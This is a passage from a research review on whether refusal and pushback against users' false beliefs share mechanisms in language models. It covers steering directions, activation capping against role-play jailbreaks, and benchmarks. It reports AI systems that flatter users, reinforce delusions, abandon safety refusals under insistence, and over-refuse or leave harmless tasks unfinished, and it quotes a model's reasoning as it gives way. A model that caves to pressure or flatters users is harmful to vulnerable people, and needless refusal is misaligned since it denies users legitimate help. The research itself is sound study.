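The experiments also measured beliefs and intentions soon after a short conversation, or at most two months later. They did not measure whether people slept, kept taking their medication, stayed in touch with relatives or avoided a reckless decision. For someone at risk, these outcomes matter more than a lower score on a belief scale, and they could get worse even as the score falls. For example, a person who has already quit their job might stop believing in a secret code but be left ashamed and alone.

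Tests with simulated users can identify clearly dangerous replies, but they can't show how real patients would respond to good ones. A trial could recruit people already receiving psychiatric care and randomly assign them to chatbots that use gentle correction, open questions or an early handover to a clinician. Their care teams could watch for deterioration and record sleep, social contact and major decisions over several months. Assigning some patients to a flattering chatbot for comparison would be unethical, so the trial could show which kind of pushback works best, but not how much better any kind is than the flattery many users have received.

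## Are refusal and pushback separate capacities inside a model?

Refusal and pushback seem to be partly separate inside a model. Researchers can make a model less sycophantic without making it refuse more harmful requests. But refusing and disagreeing both fail if the model gives in when the user insists, so both may depend on the model's ability to hold a position. An output filter is separate from the model, and linear probes read a chatbot's activations without changing them. But refusal and pushback come from the same network, so training one could strengthen or weaken the other.

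Most studies of models' internal activity examine sycophancy rather than pushback. They provide indirect evidence about pushback, because a model that stops flattering a user may still fail to correct a false premise.

### Finding and testing a direction

Researchers usually find the direction for a behaviour by subtracting a model's average activations without the behaviour from its average activations with it, as Anthropic did for its persona vectors. At each layer (one stage of the network), the activations form a list of thousands of numbers, like the coordinates of a point. If there were only two numbers, and sycophantic replies averaged (4, 1) while candid ones averaged (1, 1), the direction for sycophancy would be (3, 0).

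A direction might accompany a behaviour without affecting it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, check this by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the activations, w is the direction and α sets the strength. The behaviour should become more common when α is positive and rarer when it is negative.

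Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the direction for praise were (0, 2), its similarity to (3, 0) would be 0, and adding (0, 2) would leave the first number unchanged. The two behaviours could still affect each other, because later layers can combine both numbers.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) therefore uses a stricter standard from cognitive science, double dissociation. Two abilities count as distinct if each can fail while the other stays intact. For example, one patient's brain injury may damage speech but not comprehension, while another patient's does the reverse.

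### Refusal has several parts

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal in chat models depended on one direction. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Refusals for safety reasons were more like one another than like refusals of unclear or impossible requests. Yet adding any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The researchers attribute this to a core shared by all the refusals, plus extra parts that shape the style of each.

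*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly separates refusing for lack of knowledge from refusing for safety, with a direction for each. Adding either direction generally produced more refusals, but the model gave different reasons depending on which was added. Refusing for lack of knowledge is arguably closer to pushback, since both depend on what the model has learned about the facts.

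Recognising harm is also separate from refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a different direction for each in a model's activations. To tell them apart, they asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, and it would normally answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

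The second result is ambiguous because "No" is also a typical refusal word. The refusal direction may have left the model's judgement unchanged, or it may just have made "No" more likely. In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues accept that the direction may prompt refusal words more than a real decision to decline. The first result is stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that reads the model's internal judgement of harm. On harmful requests disguised with persuasion, it was 75% accurate for one model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

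Like refusal, pushback requires a model to recognise a problem and then act on it, and it can fail at either step. Chen, Lin and colleagues found that models detected false claims inside routine tasks but often didn't correct them. Recognising a dangerous request and recognising a false belief are different skills, but refusal and pushback could rely on the same ability to act against the user's wishes.

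### Sycophancy has several parts too

Vennemeyer's team studied three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. If a user says 18 − 12 is 5, for instance, the model might agree, call the user brilliant, or do both. The team used only questions the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so ignorance could not explain its agreement with false claims.

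In the early layers, the directions for agreeing with false claims and agreeing with true ones were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The praise direction was nearly at right angles to both throughout. Adding or subtracting one direction strongly changed the corresponding behaviour and left the other two nearly unchanged, and this pattern held in several model families. A developer who removes flattery may therefore still have a model that agrees with falsehoods.

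The result depends on which examples define the direction. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a common method that defines the direction only by contrasting agreement with disagreement. The resulting direction reduced both sycophantic agreement and agreement with correct statements, even though the model's activations distinguished the two.

Models also differ, so a result from one may not apply to another. Baez and colleagues compared the directions for giving in on a fact and giving in on an opinion. In Gemma-3-12B, the two directions had a similarity of 0.84 and worked about equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11, and each direction worked much better on its own kind of sycophancy. Using the two directions separately in Llama cut opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in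 Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable direction for giving in to user pressure.

### Refusal and sycophancy in the same model

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, studied refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B. They searched for a small set of internal connections that could reproduce the model's position along the direction for each behaviour. For refusal, 699 of about 261,000 connections (0.3%) were enough. Sycophancy took 16,451 (6.3%) when measured while the model read the prompt, and when it was measured during the reply, even the largest set they tried was not enough.

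They also tested how much of each behaviour a single direction accounts for. After disrupting the connections behind refusal, they restored only the model's position along the refusal direction, which recovered 94% of the lost refusal signal. For sycophancy, they compared the model under a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic instruction. Swapping only the position along the sycophancy direction removed 30% of the difference, while swapping everything except that position removed 49%.

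The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one comes from repairing an artificial disruption and the other from comparing natural instructions. The study also covers only one model. Still, it suggests that sycophancy is spread more widely through the network than refusal is, so a single adjustment may be less likely to fix it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also note that adding a direction can control a behaviour through connections the model doesn't normally use to produce it.

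### The Assistant Axis

The best evidence that refusal and pushback share a root comes from research on the character a chatbot plays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer questions as themselves and as 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a prophet. They subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the default assistant. A model's position along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, shows how close the model is to its usual character.

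They then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis. The drift may therefore depend more on the content of that message than on the length of the conversation.

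The model was also more likely to then answer a harmful question when its first reply had drifted further from the assistant persona (r = 0.39 to 0.52). But distance alone does not make a character dangerous, since a demon gave more harmful replies than an angel that was about equally far from the assistant.

To limit the drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

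h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position along it, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5, the formula raises a position of 3 by 2 and leaves a position of 7 unchanged. In the two models tested, capping reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

Capping also affected conversations that call for pushback. In one, a user became convinced that they were discovering a new kind of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen 3 32B replied, "You're touching the edges of something real". When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model's replies were more cautious and did not reinforce the delusion. In another, Llama 3.3 70B's reply endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, its reply identified serious distress and suggested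 contact with other people.

Capping therefore made models both harder to jailbreak and less willing to support a delusion. This could mean that refusal and pushback both belong to the assistant character and weaken together when the model drifts from it. Or capping may simply suppress unusual replies of every kind. When Lu and colleagues pushed models towards the assistant character, the models mostly redirected harmful requests to harmless answers, and refusals rose only slightly in some models. The evidence on delusions and suicidal thoughts also comes from a few chosen conversations with simulated users.

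Capping doesn't undo every learned behaviour, either. *Social Priors* (2026) tested models trained on different descriptions of AI users. All four versions had drifted from the assistant character, but capping did not affect how strongly they endorsed the outlook they had learned. Capping would also help little if the assistant character were itself sycophantic, as GPT-4o was after its April 2025 update.

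A model might disagree more readily when playing a different character. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy using directions for roles such as a sceptic or a judge, which Lu's team had released for other purposes. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports that directions for doubting characters can achieve 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built direction achieves, while keeping the model accurate when the user is right. These role directions were largely independent of the sycophancy direction, so there may be more than one way to improve pushback.

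### Can the model hold its position?

A refusal offers little protection if one more message can reverse it. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household robot tasks. Each instruction sounds ordinary, but something in the scene makes it dangerous. In one task, the operator asks the robot to put anything that needs cooling in a fridge meant for lab chemicals, and one item is a *Salmonella* culture. If the model declined, the operator pressed it up to three times, first offering reassurance, then appealing to authority, and finally complaining about the consequences of declining and repeating the request. None of these messages added information about the hazard.

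Models reversed 10% of their initial refusals when they answered questions about an imagined robot in a chat, and 22% when they controlled a simulated robot step by step. Most reversals (74%) came after the first reassurance. In the fridge task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the culture and declined, then reasoned, "Operator overrides. Put item 6 in fridge."

DeepSeek gave way in about half of the step-by-step episodes in which it had declined. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 such episodes, but gave way under pressure in 54 more. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never gave way in 1,131 episodes across all settings. Alt treats differences between models as hypotheses because the benchmark has only eleven tasks.

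In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model flagged the hazard before acting. This fits the finding that judging harm and refusing are separate capacities, and suggests that many of these models needed more help holding a position than spotting a hazard.

However, a firm model doesn't necessarily have good judgement. The two GPT models left 19% to 28% of harmless tasks unfinished, often because they stopped to ask a question, while the other models left 0% to 12% unfinished. The operator also never gave a good reason to proceed, so the benchmark can't show whether a model weighs objections or ignores them. Ignoring them would be a serious flaw in pushback, because the user may be right.

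*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) covers both behaviours in one test. Each of 60 models faced users who became more insistent over four messages. Some users claimed that 5 × 9 is 54 or wanted encouragement to quit their job and trade stocks, which calls for pushback. Others wanted something the model should refuse to write, such as a doctor's note for a sick day they had not taken. Models gave way in 22% of conversations in the first three scenes and 34% in six later ones. More capable models gave way less often, with rank correlations of −0.64 and −0.69.

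This fits the idea that refusal and pushback share an ability to hold a position. But newer models may have improved at each for separate reasons, since developers have worked on both. A more informative test would compare models of the same age to see whether those that keep refusing also keep correcting. The scoring is also open to dispute, because Parikh decided which position each model should keep and counted a model's apology for a warning as giving way.

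*Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar common factor for yielding to one user and yielding to a group.

### Does improving one improve the other?

Some training methods assume that refusal and pushback are linked. Consistency training treats sycophancy and unsafe compliance as one problem, and Frictive Policy Optimization counts refusal as one of several interventions. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested the link by training three Qwen3.5 models on sycophantic replies mixed with ordinary examples. In some runs, they limited how much sycophancy the model learned by adding a sycophancy direction during training, as developers can with persona vectors. They then gave each model 296 harmful requests.

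Reducing sycophancy did not reliably increase refusals. In the largest model, limiting the sycophancy it learned lowered its sycophancy rate by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training, but raised refusals by only 1.7 points. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals fell by 7.1 points. When the researchers reversed the direction, sycophancy rose and refusals barely changed.

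The results were different when each request ended with user pressure, such as praise or disappointment:

| Model | Change in refusals after sycophantic training (points) | Gain from limiting the sycophancy learned (points) | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | −7.8 | +17.6 | More than all |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −25.3 | +14.5 | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −27.7 | +26.4 | 95% |

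A developer who makes a model less sycophantic should therefore not expect it to refuse plain requests more often, though the model may give in less easily under pressure. The second conclusion is less certain, because Wang and colleagues selected which trained versions to report and some of the recipes were exploratory. One seventh of the examples that defined the sycophancy direction also involved harmful requests, so the direction may already have contained information about refusal. This makes the recovery under pressure less surprising, but it is then harder to explain why refusal of plain requests did not improve.

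Ibrahim and colleagues' work on warmth also suggests that refusal and pushback are separate, since warm models corrected fewer false beliefs but refused harmful requests about as often as before. Both studies change how agreeable a model is and then measure refusal, which provides only half of a double dissociation. The other half would be to change refusal and measure pushback.

A fuller experiment could start with four copies of one model. One would get refusal training, one would get pushback training, one would get the same amount of unrelated training, and one would stay unchanged. Researchers would then test all four on harmful requests and false beliefs, with and without user pressure. The possible results would support different conclusions:

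| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Each kind of training improves only its own behaviour | Refusal and pushback are separate capacities |
| Each also improves the other, even without user pressure | They have a common root |
| Each improves the other only under user pressure | The judgements are separate, but the ability to hold a position is shared |
| Each also increases refusals of harmless requests and disputes over true claims | The model has become more contrary |

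To detect the last result, the tests would need to include harmless requests and users who are right. Wang's team put the pressure in the same message as the request, so the tests should also continue it over many turns. Some users should give good evidence against the model's position, so that a model that never changes its position can't get the top score.
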